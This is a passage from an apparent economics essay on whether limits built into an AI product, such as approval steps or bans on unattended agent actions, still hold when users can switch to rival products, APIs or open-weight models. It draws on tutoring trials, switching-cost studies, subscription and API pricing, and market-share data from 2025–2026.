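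So a difference confined to the application layer changed students' unaided performance by about a sixth. An outside developer who called GPT-4 through the API would have had neither the rule about hints nor the teachers' solutions. However, a teacher and a staff member watched every class to make sure nobody opened another website, and practically nobody did. The experiment therefore measures how a product's design affects people who stay with it, but not how many students would have stayed with GPT Tutor at home, where they could also open ordinary ChatGPT.

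The result is also three years old, and later trials do not show that free access to AI generally harms learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without off-the-shelf AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and the gain was still there a week later.

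The other trials that Contractor and Reyes review had mixed results. Dental students in Wuhan who had ChatGPT as well as training videos scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on an unaided test of practical skill than those who had only the videos. Among 69 children and teenagers learning to program, an AI coding tool greatly improved their work during training but made no detectable difference on a test without it immediately afterwards.

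Restrictions haven't always helped either. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes with an economics text. Some had a tutor based on GPT-4 the whole time, some got it only after ten minutes of reading, and some never had it. The researchers expected the delay to help because it would make students read first. But students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who never had it. The delayed group's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

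The difference between the two tutor groups was 0.21 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066). Students who had to wait for the tutor sent a burst of long questions as soon as it appeared, which Fischer and colleagues think broke up their studying. A cautious design can thus leave users worse off even if they all keep using the product.

A trial with 572 students at the University of Nottingham tested advice instead of a restriction. The students had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and then about 20 minutes of practice questions. Some had ordinary ChatGPT, some had ChatGPT with written tips on using it to learn, and others could only browse the web. In an unaided exam, neither ChatGPT group differed detectably from the web group. The tips were addressed to the students, who could ignore them, whereas the rule about hints in the Turkish experiment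 was an instruction to the model.

None of these trials repeats the comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor with a current model. A model that rarely gets school mathematics wrong would remove one of GPT Tutor's advantages, but it would also make the answers students copy from GPT Base more reliable. The Turkish experiment is still good evidence that instructions alone can change what people get out of a model, though it is weak evidence of how large the effect is today. The later trials show that a designer can easily misjudge which restriction will help.

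Instructions for teaching take little effort to write. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers built each AI tutor from a model and two prompts, one for planning lessons and one for live tutoring. Students preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, gained about as much from these tutors as from human ones. An outside developer can therefore add protective instructions to a model as easily as leave them out. Whether the developer adds them depends on what customers want and who is checking.

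### Settings that people can change

ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, applies much the same idea as GPT Tutor but is optional. Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) describes how it leads students through a problem with questions suited to their aims and level. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* says the feature consists of custom system instructions, which the company chose because it could revise them quickly, even though they cause some inconsistent behaviour.

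Ordinary ChatGPT is still the default, and students can switch study mode on or off during a conversation. A student who gets tired of its guiding questions can turn it off and doesn't need an API key or a rival product. OpenAI's team agrees that the ordinary version can act as an "answer machine", according to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026).

OpenAI has also run a randomized study with more than 300 college students preparing for neuroscience and microeconomics exams. The company was still analysing the data when it published *Understanding AI and learning outcomes*, but says early results give it confidence in this style of teaching. The overall effect will depend as much on how many students turn the mode on as on how well it works. If the mode raised a student's score by 10% and one student in twenty used it, the average score would rise by 0.5%. A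 school that could make the mode the default for its pupils' accounts would reach most of them with the same instructions.

At launch, OpenAI said it planned to train this behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked. Outside developers would then get a model somewhat more likely to teach, and those who wanted plain answers would have to instruct it to give them.

Defaults have less effect on people with a good reason to change them. Sonnet was the default model on Claude.ai in February 2026, yet Anthropic found that Opus handled 51% of use by paying customers, who could choose between them. Opus's share was 55% for computing tasks and 45% for educational ones. These figures measure use, not people, so a minority of heavy users who always pick Opus could account for much of Opus's share.

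Approval steps show a similar pattern. Claude Code normally asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can tell it to go ahead without asking. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users automatically approved all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Many of them seem to have stopped checking each step in advance and started watching for trouble.

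People kept the default less often as they gained experience, but even the most experienced group used some form of approval in more than half of its sessions. Experience may explain only part of the change. People who stay for 750 sessions probably differed from the start from those who quit after ten, and they may work on projects where mistakes are easy to undo.

On Claude.ai, more experienced users delegate less. Business Data Solutions reports that people who had signed up at least six months earlier simply handed Claude a task in 29.4% of conversations, compared with 38.1% for everyone else. Anthropic had guessed that sophisticated users would automate more and says these figures count against this, though early adopters may always have been different. Both results can be true. A programmer may let Claude Code run unattended all morning because tests will catch most errors, then spend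 the afternoon revising the wording of a proposal with Claude.

Heavy users matter out of proportion to their number when the aim is to limit total agent use. Suppose 900 people each run one session a week and approve everything automatically in 20% of sessions, while 100 people each run 50 sessions a week and do so in 40%. The heavy users are a tenth of the people but account for 2,000 of the 2,180 sessions with automatic approval.

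## Switching costs for users and developers

A user who wants an agent and finds no setting for one has to look for another product. A switching cost is the money, time, data or performance they lose by moving. The higher it is, the fewer people will leave a product to get around its limits.

Users often don't have to leave one product to use another. A traveller can keep the advisory assistant for planning trips and pay another company for an agent that books them. Adding the agent might only mean paying for a second subscription and entering card details and preferences again. Companies seem to do the same. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 11% of enterprise teams changed model providers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already used. It concludes that companies add AI suppliers and rarely replace them.

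### What users would lose

*Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapur on how AI companies might keep business customers, argues that products are much harder to switch than models because of the material they accumulate through use. After a year, an assistant may hold a traveller's seat preferences, the airports they avoid and several hundred old conversations, and it may have access to their email and calendar. For a company, the material includes uploaded documents, custom skills and whole workflows. Contracts add to the cost, since a firm that has prepaid for credits or signed for several years loses money by leaving early. If the assistant comes bundled with software the firm already buys, as Copilot does with Microsoft 365, it appears to be free, which makes any rival look expensive.

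Narayanan and Kapur also describe psychological switching costs. Workers become skilled at directing one company's agent and may forget how to do the task without it. Some users grow attached to a model's personality, as the GPT-4o protests showed. When quality is hard to judge, as with strategic advice, buyers tend to stay with a brand they trust even if switching would be free.

A private user who switches assistants can recover much of what the old one stored. Most of what an assistant remembers is text, so the user can ask it to write out everything it knows about them and paste that into another assistant. They have to log in again to each connected account. Old conversations are bulkier, and people who switch may leave them behind.

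Employees can't easily switch to a product their employer hasn't approved. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, each extra supplier brings a company a security review, a bill in a format that doesn't match the others, and another administrative console to monitor. If a firm has approved only the cautious assistant, an employee who wants an agent must either persuade the firm to take on this work or use an agent against its rules.

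*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports how 69 people who paid for ChatGPT said they would respond to a 25% price rise. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 15% would stop using AI tools. The sample is small and the question was hypothetical, and it is hard to believe that one in seven would really give up AI over about $5 a month. Unlike a price rise, a ban on unattended booking also bothers only the subscribers who want that feature. Still, the answers don't suggest that most users feel trapped.

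### Moving a program to another model

If the developer of the flight-booking agent replaces Claude with a GPT model, they need some adapter code because the two providers format tool calls differently (*Token Economics for LLM Agents*, 2026). A shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol removes part of this work, but applications still handle logins and model selection in their own ways.

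A model router lowers switching costs further. OpenRouter, the best-known one, sells access to hundreds of models through a single API and charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit. A developer who uses it can switch models by editing the model's name in their code. Narayanan and Kapur think such tools have largely eliminated the friction of moving between APIs.

Developers who switch models still have to test the new one. A travel-booking app's instructions may include a sentence that stops Claude from guessing the departure airport, and the new model may need a different sentence. Suppose the old model picked the wrong date in one booking out of 500, while the new one gets dates right but wrongly buys a non-refundable fare just as often. The error rate hasn't changed, but the developer needs a new check before payment, and support staff need a new answer for customers who complain. The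 scaffold may also need changes, because a loop that suits one model can limit another.

Stored conversations are cheap to move, but a customer who moves a long history to a new provider loses the discount for recently processed text on the first request. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested this by sending identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had already processed them and to a Qwen model that had not. With a history of 100,000 tokens, Qwen's full price per token was about 20 times DeepSeek's discounted price, and Qwen split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens. Together, these factors imply that Qwen would cost about 28 times as much, though the measured difference was smaller.

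The penalty for switching is small in dollar terms. At $0.23 per million tokens, an average price for open-weight models in 2025, Qwen's version of the history would cost about three cents. Sending it to Qwen was 44% cheaper than sending it to DeepSeek without the discount. The penalty comes from losing the discount, which a program soon regains if it keeps working with the new provider.

A developer who only wants to avoid one product's limits does not face most of these switching costs, because they keep the same model and already know what mistakes it tends to make.

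### How developers substitute between models

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens its customers send to each model, so economists can see how use changes when a new model is released. For *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected daily figures for 249 models from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, while use of DeepSeek's models and GPT-4o showed no obvious change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew as quickly as use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but use of the models Fradkin compared it with did not visibly fall, so it seems to have attracted new use.

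*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to December 2025 and added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Customers changed models readily. The ten most-used models in December had about 60% of OpenRouter's traffic, and none of them had existed in February. But much of the movement at Anthropic was from one Claude model to the next. The paper reports that use of Claude 3.5 fell by nearly as much as use of Claude 3.7 rose.

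Neither study could assign models to customers at random. Both compared use before and after each release, so a large app that happened to join OpenRouter in the same week could skew the results.

The two studies seem to conflict on how many models customers use at once. Fradkin found that popular apps used a mix of models. In the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. In the Azure data, slightly more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others still relied on one model for over 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues think those firms were mainly experimenting.

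This is probably because an app like Cline pools the choices of many programmers, who may each have a favourite model, whereas a firm on Azure usually makes one choice for its own software. Azure also sold mostly OpenAI's models at the time, so many firms that used two models probably still had one supplier.

Low prices alone don't draw many developers away from closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet closed models kept roughly 60% to 75% of OpenRouter's traffic for most of 2025. OpenRouter's own usage study, *State of AI* (2026), likewise found that price by itself explained little about which models people used. This may reflect switching costs, or closed models may be better in ways benchmarks don't measure.

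Demirer and colleagues also estimated how customers respond when several companies host the same open-weight model at different prices. A 1% higher price was associated with about 1.1% less use. That is a mild response, given that customers could get the identical model elsewhere without rewriting any prompts. Some of the response may not reflect customers' decisions, because OpenRouter can choose the host automatically and takes price into account.

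Large savings do persuade some firms to switch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. The marketplace data, however, cover customers of a service designed for easy switching and leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or another chat app directly. If even these customers mostly stay with a familiar family of models, frustrated users of a cautious product may well try an outside agent built on the same model before they try a rival's model. The terms on which the model's maker sells API access would then matter more.

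### A flat subscription against API rates

For heavy users, the largest switching cost may be the price of the same model outside its maker's product. AI companies sell flat monthly subscriptions to their own products but charge by the token for the API. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that can run Claude, estimated that for agent use, a subscription covers tokens worth roughly 15 to 30 times its price. At that rate, a $200 plan could cover $3,000 to $6,000 worth of tokens.

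Suppose a programmer has an agent attempt 1,000 software repairs a month. The table shows the average API cost of one attempt, taken from Vals AI's September 2026 benchmark results, multiplied by 1,000. The first row is correct only if the work fits within the plan's limits, as Zed's estimate implies.

| How the programmer runs the agent | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, on a $200 subscription | $200 |
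| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, at API rates | $670 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in mini-SWE-agent, at API rates | $1,920 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at API rates | $40 |

If this programmer leaves Claude Code for a simple outside loop but keeps the same model, their bill rises almost tenfold. If they also switch to Luna, the bill falls by four fifths. Luna solved more of these tasks than Opus 4.8 did, but it might not replace Claude for a programmer with harder work.

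By contrast, someone who needs ten repairs a month would pay about $19 to use Opus 4.8 in the outside loop, roughly the price of Anthropic's $20 Pro plan. A flat subscription therefore gives heavy users a much stronger reason to stay than it gives light users, and only as long as they insist on using one company's model.

Anthropic's subsidized product is itself an agent, so the subsidy encourages agent use. A company with a cautious assistant could use the same pricing structure to discourage agent use, by including a generous amount of step-by-step help in its subscription and charging full API rates for everything else.

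### Claude subscriptions in outside scaffolds

Anthropic spent much of 2026 deciding whether subscribers could use their plans' cheaper rates in third-party software. By late 2025, it had already stated in its documentation that outside developers could not build products on Claude.ai's subscription limits without its prior approval and should use API keys instead. Many subscribers had nonetheless connected their plans to OpenClaw, a free open-source agent program.

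On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover use in OpenClaw. The Next Web (2026) reported that subscribers could still run Claude there if they paid separately for "extra usage", and that thousands of them faced costs up to 50 times as high as before. Anthropic planned to extend the rule to all outside scaffolds within weeks. In Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Anthropic's Boris Cherny said the company had not designed its subscriptions for the way these tools use computing power, and that it was giving priority to customers of its own products and API.

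On 13 May Anthropic offered a compromise. From 15 June, subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside tools, worth $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. The credit would also have to cover the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, and "claude -p", a command that runs Claude Code from a script. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*, unused credit would expire each month, and a subscriber who ran out would have to pay API rates or stop.

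The programmer with 1,000 repairs would still have paid $1,920. The $200 subscription would have included $200 of credit, and the remaining $1,720 of use in mini-SWE-agent would have cost extra.

On 15 June, the day the planned change was due to start, Anthropic announced in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* that it had paused it. For now, the SDK, "claude -p" and third-party apps would still draw on subscription limits.

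That statement appears to restore what Anthropic had taken away in April, but the situation was less clear in practice. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) describes a July login to the coding agent Pi with a Claude subscription. Pi displayed a warning that Anthropic would charge for the session by the token, outside the plan's limits. The warning may have been out of date, or Anthropic may have treated some tools differently.

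Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page also forbids developers from offering a Claude.ai login in their apps or sending requests through their users' plans. Perhaps the two pages apply to different people, so a subscriber can run a personal script on their own plan but a company can't build a business on its customers' plans. A person who downloads OpenClaw and logs in could reasonably think they belong to either group.

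On 7 October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans, but not to Pro. Subscribers can spend them on the API, on Anthropic-hosted agents, and on the SDK or "claude -p" when they use an API key. If they log in with their plan instead, their use of the SDK or "claude -p" still counts against the plan's limits. The October notice does not mention third-party apps, which the June notice listed. But most outside scaffolds accept an API key, so the new credits should pay for at least some use of them.

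### Where OpenClaw's users went

There seem to be no figures on what OpenClaw's users did after April. Axios reported that some were looking into models they could run on their own machines. It also reported that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, whom OpenAI had hired, shared workarounds. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), OpenAI saw a chance to win power users for its own coding agent when Anthropic announced the credit plan in May.

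In the Invidious Musings post, a developer describes replacing Claude Sonnet with Qwen and GLM models, reached through a router, for daily work. The developer disliked Claude Code's interface and wanted to work in OpenCode, but would have had to pay API rates to use Claude there. The post is angry, and the developer had already cut back on handing whole tasks to agents, so it is weak evidence about the typical user. It does show that the switch was practical for ordinary coding by mid-2026.

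None of these people needed to give up agents. Some probably switched to Claude Code, as Anthropic intended, and others to Codex or an open-weight model. Anthropic wanted to save computing capacity, so it could count all of these switches as successes. For a company that closed the same route to reduce risky agent use, they would be failures, and it would have particular reason to regret the switches to local models.

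### When the supplier withdraws

The provider may also stop selling to outside developers. Cursor, a code editor that lets programmers choose among several companies' models, had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years when SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026. SpaceX already owned xAI, one of OpenAI's competitors.

On 28 August OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract with Cursor. It proposed to shut off access on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, and said that Cursor would not get its future models. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" (The AI Downside, *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off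 From Its Models*, 2026).

Cursor's customers had ways around the loss. OpenAI would still let them enter a personal API key in Cursor or use OpenAI's extension for the editor. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) cautioned that a personal key could not reproduce several of Cursor's most convenient features, which depend on access that Cursor arranges. Customers could also pick another model from the same menu. Euronext reported that Anthropic said, within hours of OpenAI's announcement, that it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

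Cursor and OpenAI were in talks after the announcement, and the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* said the date could still change. It is unclear whether the shutoff went ahead on 12 November.

Either way, the dispute shows the limits of a provider's control over wrappers. OpenAI could threaten to cut off a large, well-known customer because their custom contract had a clause about changes of ownership. But individual programmers could still connect the same editor to the same models with their own API keys. To stop them, OpenAI would have had to act against many small accounts, most of which had done nothing wrong.

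OpenAI tightened its general rules on 21 October, with effect from 20 November. Its *Usage policies* (2026) require OpenAI's prior approval for any "model-access intermediary platform" or other service that gives third parties direct access to its models. The rule plainly covers routers. If OpenAI refused to approve a router, that router's customers would need a separate OpenAI account and a second connection in their code.

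The rule exempts applications that only use OpenAI's models to power their features. A company that sells a flight-booking agent can therefore continue without OpenAI's permission, so the change barely weakens the wrapper argument. OpenAI could impose stricter requirements, as it has before. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve each application, and until November 2022 they had to register their applications with the company.

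Narayanan and Kapur cite a prediction by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that leading labs will let their API businesses shrink in order to protect more profitable products. Outside developers would then have to build on older or open-weight models, and a lab's decisions about its own products would matter much more.

### Who can move cheaply

Companies that buy a finished assistant for their staff find it hardest to switch, because their documents, workflows, contracts and security reviews are tied to that product. Their employees are even less able to switch, since they can't approve a replacement themselves. The comparison with carbon leakage suggested that businesses would escape a limit more readily than casual users. That holds for businesses that write their own software and pay for models by the token, but much less for a law firm or a hospital that has spent a year fitting one product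 into its work.

Heavy users of agents on a flat subscription face a high cost to switch if they want to keep the same model, but a small one if a cheaper model will do. Developers who already use a router can try a rival model in minutes, although they still have to test it. A developer who wants the same model without the product's limits needs only an API key and a scaffold, unless the provider has a reason to refuse access.

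Casual users lose little by switching products because they have short histories, no contracts and modest bills. If they accept a product's limits, the reason is more likely to be habit or lack of interest than what they would lose by leaving. People who want an agent for fraud or harassment are in nearly the same position. They don't need an employer's approval or an assistant that remembers their preferences, and many will pay API rates if the scheme earns enough.

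## Market share and the reach of one product's design

A limit affects only activity that would otherwise happen in the product. In the leakage formula, *s* is the product's share of all agent use, which can be very different from its share of AI users. If 100 million people use the travel assistant to compare fares and hardly any want it to book trips, a ban on unattended booking has little effect. The same ban could have a large effect in a program with only 50,000 business customers if each books hundreds of trips a week.

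### Few users, much of the output

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured this difference within OpenAI's products. They compared ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, over the 28 days to 11 June 2026.

| Type of account | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens that came from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | under 1% | 16.5% |
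| Organisation | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

Among individual customers, the average Codex user therefore generated at least about 20 times as much output in Codex as the average ChatGPT user did in ChatGPT. A limit on long unattended tasks in Codex would inconvenience fewer than 1% of individual customers, but it could affect up to a sixth of the output the models produce for the whole group.

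Tokens are a poor measure of harm. An agent may write thousands of lines of harmless code, while a mistaken payment takes only a few words. ChatGPT also does some of an agent's work. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. If ChatGPT handled 20 turns for every one in Codex (an invented ratio), it would account for about 88% of the turns that used tools. Johnston and colleagues caution that tool use is an imperfect proxy for agency, since some of it happens in simple conversations. Which product's share matters more depends on the limit. Codex's share matters most for a cap on day-long tasks, and ChatGPT's may matter more for a rule about confirming purchases.

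### Users, revenue and tokens

The study covers one company, and nobody seems to publish a breakdown of agent use across the whole market. The available figures count different things. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's total users. *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网), gives the number who use Codex or ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports Google's figures, and MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* includes a forecast for Claude from the research firm Emarketer. The revenue figures come from an Anthropic announcement quoted by Willison (2026) and from estimates in Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge*. The API volume figure was published by OpenAI itself.

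| Product | Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's products | 1.2 billion | People per week | September 2026 |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | over 35 million | People per week | September 2026 |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion | People per month | October 2026 |
| Claude | 5.4% | Share of US internet users (forecast) | 2026 |
| Claude Code | over $2.5 billion | Annualised revenue | February 2026 |
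| Cursor | $2 billion | Annualised revenue (estimate) | early 2026 |
| Codex | $1 billion | Annualised revenue (estimate) | January 2026 |
| Google's APIs | nearly 32 billion | Tokens per minute, all purposes | autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI's APIs | over 15 billion | Tokens per minute, all purposes | early 2026 |

About 3% of OpenAI's weekly users used one of its two main agent products in September. Emarketer expects nearly seven times as many Americans to use ChatGPT as Claude in 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Code earned about two and a half times as much as OpenAI's Codex early that year. Someone who judged Anthropic by the number of people who chat with Claude would therefore badly underestimate the effect of a limit in Claude Code.

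Cursor's revenue is the best evidence here of how large an outside agent can become. By these estimates it earned four fifths as much as Claude Code, so a limit only in Claude Code would have missed a lot of agent use even if nobody had switched. Revenue is only a rough guide to use, since a flat subscription can cover tokens worth many times its price. Some of Cursor's income goes to the companies whose models it offers, so adding its revenue to theirs would count the same money twice.

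Anthropic does not publish the number of people who use Claude Code, as Amplifying (2026) notes. Claude Code's 22.6 million weekly downloads from npm, a library of software packages, include repeated installations by automated systems. An Anthropic executive quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Predicts Demand For Cowork Agent To Dwarf Claude Code* said that Cowork had caught on faster than Claude Code did, but gave no count. OpenClaw is free, and its users pay model companies directly, so it has no sales figures to indicate its size. API volumes don't show how much agents are used, because other products, such as translation services, also use tokens.

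Any estimate of *s* also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported just over 5 million weekly Codex users in June. The September figure is seven times as high, although it includes ChatGPT Work.

### Whether restraint drives customers away

One objection to product limits is that they are self-defeating, because a company that restricts its product loses customers to less careful rivals, and with them its influence over how people use AI.

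Leakage already includes the blocked requests that move elsewhere. The further objection is that people who leave may move the rest of their use too, and that new customers may choose the rival from the start. If 100 of the travel assistant's 1,000 users buy an outside agent, its maker can still warn them about non-refundable fares as long as they keep the assistant for planning, but not if they cancel it. The loss may also grow. Suppose a product has 40% of all agent use and its limit removes 14% of the total, as in the earlier example. If the product's share then shrinks by a fifth every year, after five years it will be about 13%, and the limit will remove less than 5%.

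A company could lose most of its influence over agents while announcing record user numbers. If every individual Codex user left OpenAI, for example, the company would lose under 1% of its individual users but at least a sixth of the output it generates for individuals.

The financial cost of a limit depends on who the company's paying customers are. A chat company whose customers rarely want an agent loses little revenue by forbidding agents, but it also prevents little agent use. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, and Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that 11,900 of its customers spend more than $100,000. It could therefore lose a lot of money by upsetting a fairly small number of firms.

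AI companies behave as if they lose customers when they limit how much people can use their products. In July 2026, OpenAI suspended a cap on agent use in each five-hour period on its paid plans. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% hours after OpenAI announced its seven-millionth agent user. These quotas rationed computing power, though, and people may object much more to running out of messages than to a confirmation button.

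Anthropic makes a similar case about its research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, concludes that Anthropic will not slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A company selling shares has good reason to emphasise growth, and slowing research is a far bigger sacrifice than adding an approval step. But the filing suggests that even a company known for caution doubts it can hold back much on its own.

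Cases where a product actually changed are less discouraging, though none is a clean test. Claude Code's weekly users doubled in the first six weeks of 2026, even though it asks for approval by default. Users can turn the prompts off, so this shows only that a product can grow quickly with a cautious default. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite loud protests, ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News, to 1.2 billion in September. But only one user in a thousand was still choosing that model each day, so losing them would barely have changed the total.

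Customers sometimes leave because they think a company is too permissive. Fortune (2026) reported in March that some people were boycotting ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. In the same month, Claude's desktop visitors in the United States rose 130%, according to Comscore, while ChatGPT's rose 19%. ChatGPT still gained more visitors, about 5.4 million to Claude's 1.5 million, because it started from a much larger base. Weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had more than tripled since early February. The boycott may have helped Claude, but ChatGPT evidently kept growing, and agent users seem to have cared more about the new Codex model released that month. The dispute was also about the company's customers, not a limit in the product.

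A company could measure the effect directly by adding a confirmation step for a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half are still active three months later. Until a company publishes such a test, it is reasonable to expect mild limits to drive away few customers and a ban on popular agent features to drive away more, especially among heavy users.

### Distribution through search, apps and employers

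People often use an AI product because it came with something else. Google can place Gemini on Android phones, in the Chrome browser and in its search engine. AI Mode, Google's conversational search, had more than a billion monthly users by July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Rijo reports that Google plans to add agents to Search that can make bookings and purchases. If Google has those agents ask before paying, that limit will apply to many people who never chose an AI product and wouldn't think to look for another.

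In July 2026, on the day it launched GPT-5.6, OpenAI moved Codex from a separate app into the ChatGPT desktop app and introduced ChatGPT Work. Within days, the two agents together had over 8 million users. The better model, more prominent position and looser quotas came at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网, also criticized OpenAI for not defining an "active" user or separating new users from people who had moved over from the old app.

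Employers can make it even harder for users to switch products, because they choose the software and connect it to the company's files. Codex reached 17.3% of OpenAI's organisational users in June but under 1% of its individual ones. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on a model's abilities, people would use it similarly wherever it was available. They attribute much of the difference to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and ways of reviewing the results. This counts against the wrapper argument's premise that people who can get an agent will use one.

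OpenAI's own staff, however, have almost entirely replaced ChatGPT with Codex. They have no usage caps, plenty of colleagues to learn from and an enthusiastic employer. If other workplaces become more like OpenAI, the obstacles that now discourage people from using agents will weaken. Few law firms or hospitals are likely to offer these conditions soon, but a limit that works because agents are inconvenient may become less effective each year.

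Good distribution doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Microsoft puts its Copilot assistant in Windows and Office, yet Comscore counted 5 million US desktop visitors to Copilot in March 2026, compared with 34 million for ChatGPT. The count may leave out people who use Copilot inside Word or Excel. Programmers have been especially willing to use rival products. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's major engineering teams had widely adopted Claude Code, although Microsoft sells a competitor, GitHub Copilot. UncoverAlpha's *Anthropic's Claude Code is having its "ChatGPT" moment* describes a survey of 99 professional developers in which 29 used several agents at the same time.

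The largest consumer product can also lose market share. In Comscore figures that Rijo cites, ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not publish margins of error, and a product's share can fall even when none of its users leave. But a company that relies on its present share to make a limit effective may not keep that share for long.

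Distribution is most effective at keeping casual users and employees, who are also the most likely to accept whatever the product does. Developers who run many agents are the hardest to keep.

### Rival models and limits on the API

A provider could respond to the wrapper argument by moving a limit from its product to its API. A developer who wanted to avoid the limit would then need a different model, so the quality of rival models would matter.

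On one popular test, two rival models are practically equal. Vals AI's results for SWE-bench Verified in September 2026 put Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro second with 96.4%. DeepSeek's model cost ten cents a task, compared with $1.29 for Claude Opus 5. The difference in score is three software repairs out of 500, which is well within chance. Claude Opus 5's lead does not widen on the longer tasks. Of the 42 repairs rated at one to four hours of human work, DeepSeek's model solved all and Claude Opus 5 solved about 38.

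DeepSeek published the parameters of earlier models, including V3 and R1, so V4 Pro is probably open-weight too, but Vals AI's table does not list the licence of the version it tested. When only one provider adopts a limit, developers can avoid it without open weights. If Anthropic forbade unattended purchases through its API, for example, a developer could rent DeepSeek's model from DeepSeek. Open weights become decisive when many providers adopt the same limit, or when a government imposes it on them, because people who already have the parameters can keep running the model.

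Smaller open-weight models are also good enough for much of this work. Qwen 3.8 27B solved 86.0% of the tasks, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. In November, Willison wrote about running the Qwen model on his laptop.

SWE-bench Verified probably makes the models look more alike than they are, because the best ones solve nearly everything in it and their training data may include the published fixes. DeepSWE is better suited to finding a gap because its tasks are freshly written. Epoch AI describes it as 113 long tasks from 91 projects in five programming languages. Each model attempts the full set four times, which reduces the influence of luck. Two models could nearly tie on easy repairs and still differ greatly on tasks like these, and a near-tie on easy repairs is almost no evidence of how well either model would handle an airline's website.

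The size of that difference largely determines how much agent use an API limit can remove. Suppose one provider's models account for 30% of all agent use, including use through outside products, and the provider blocks half of that use at the API. If rival models are clearly worse and only 20% of the blocked use moves to them, the limit removes 12% of all agent use. If rival models are just as good and 80% moves, it removes 3%. Developers don't always switch when an equal model is available, as the OpenRouter data showed, but a ban on something they need is a much stronger reason to switch than a lower price.

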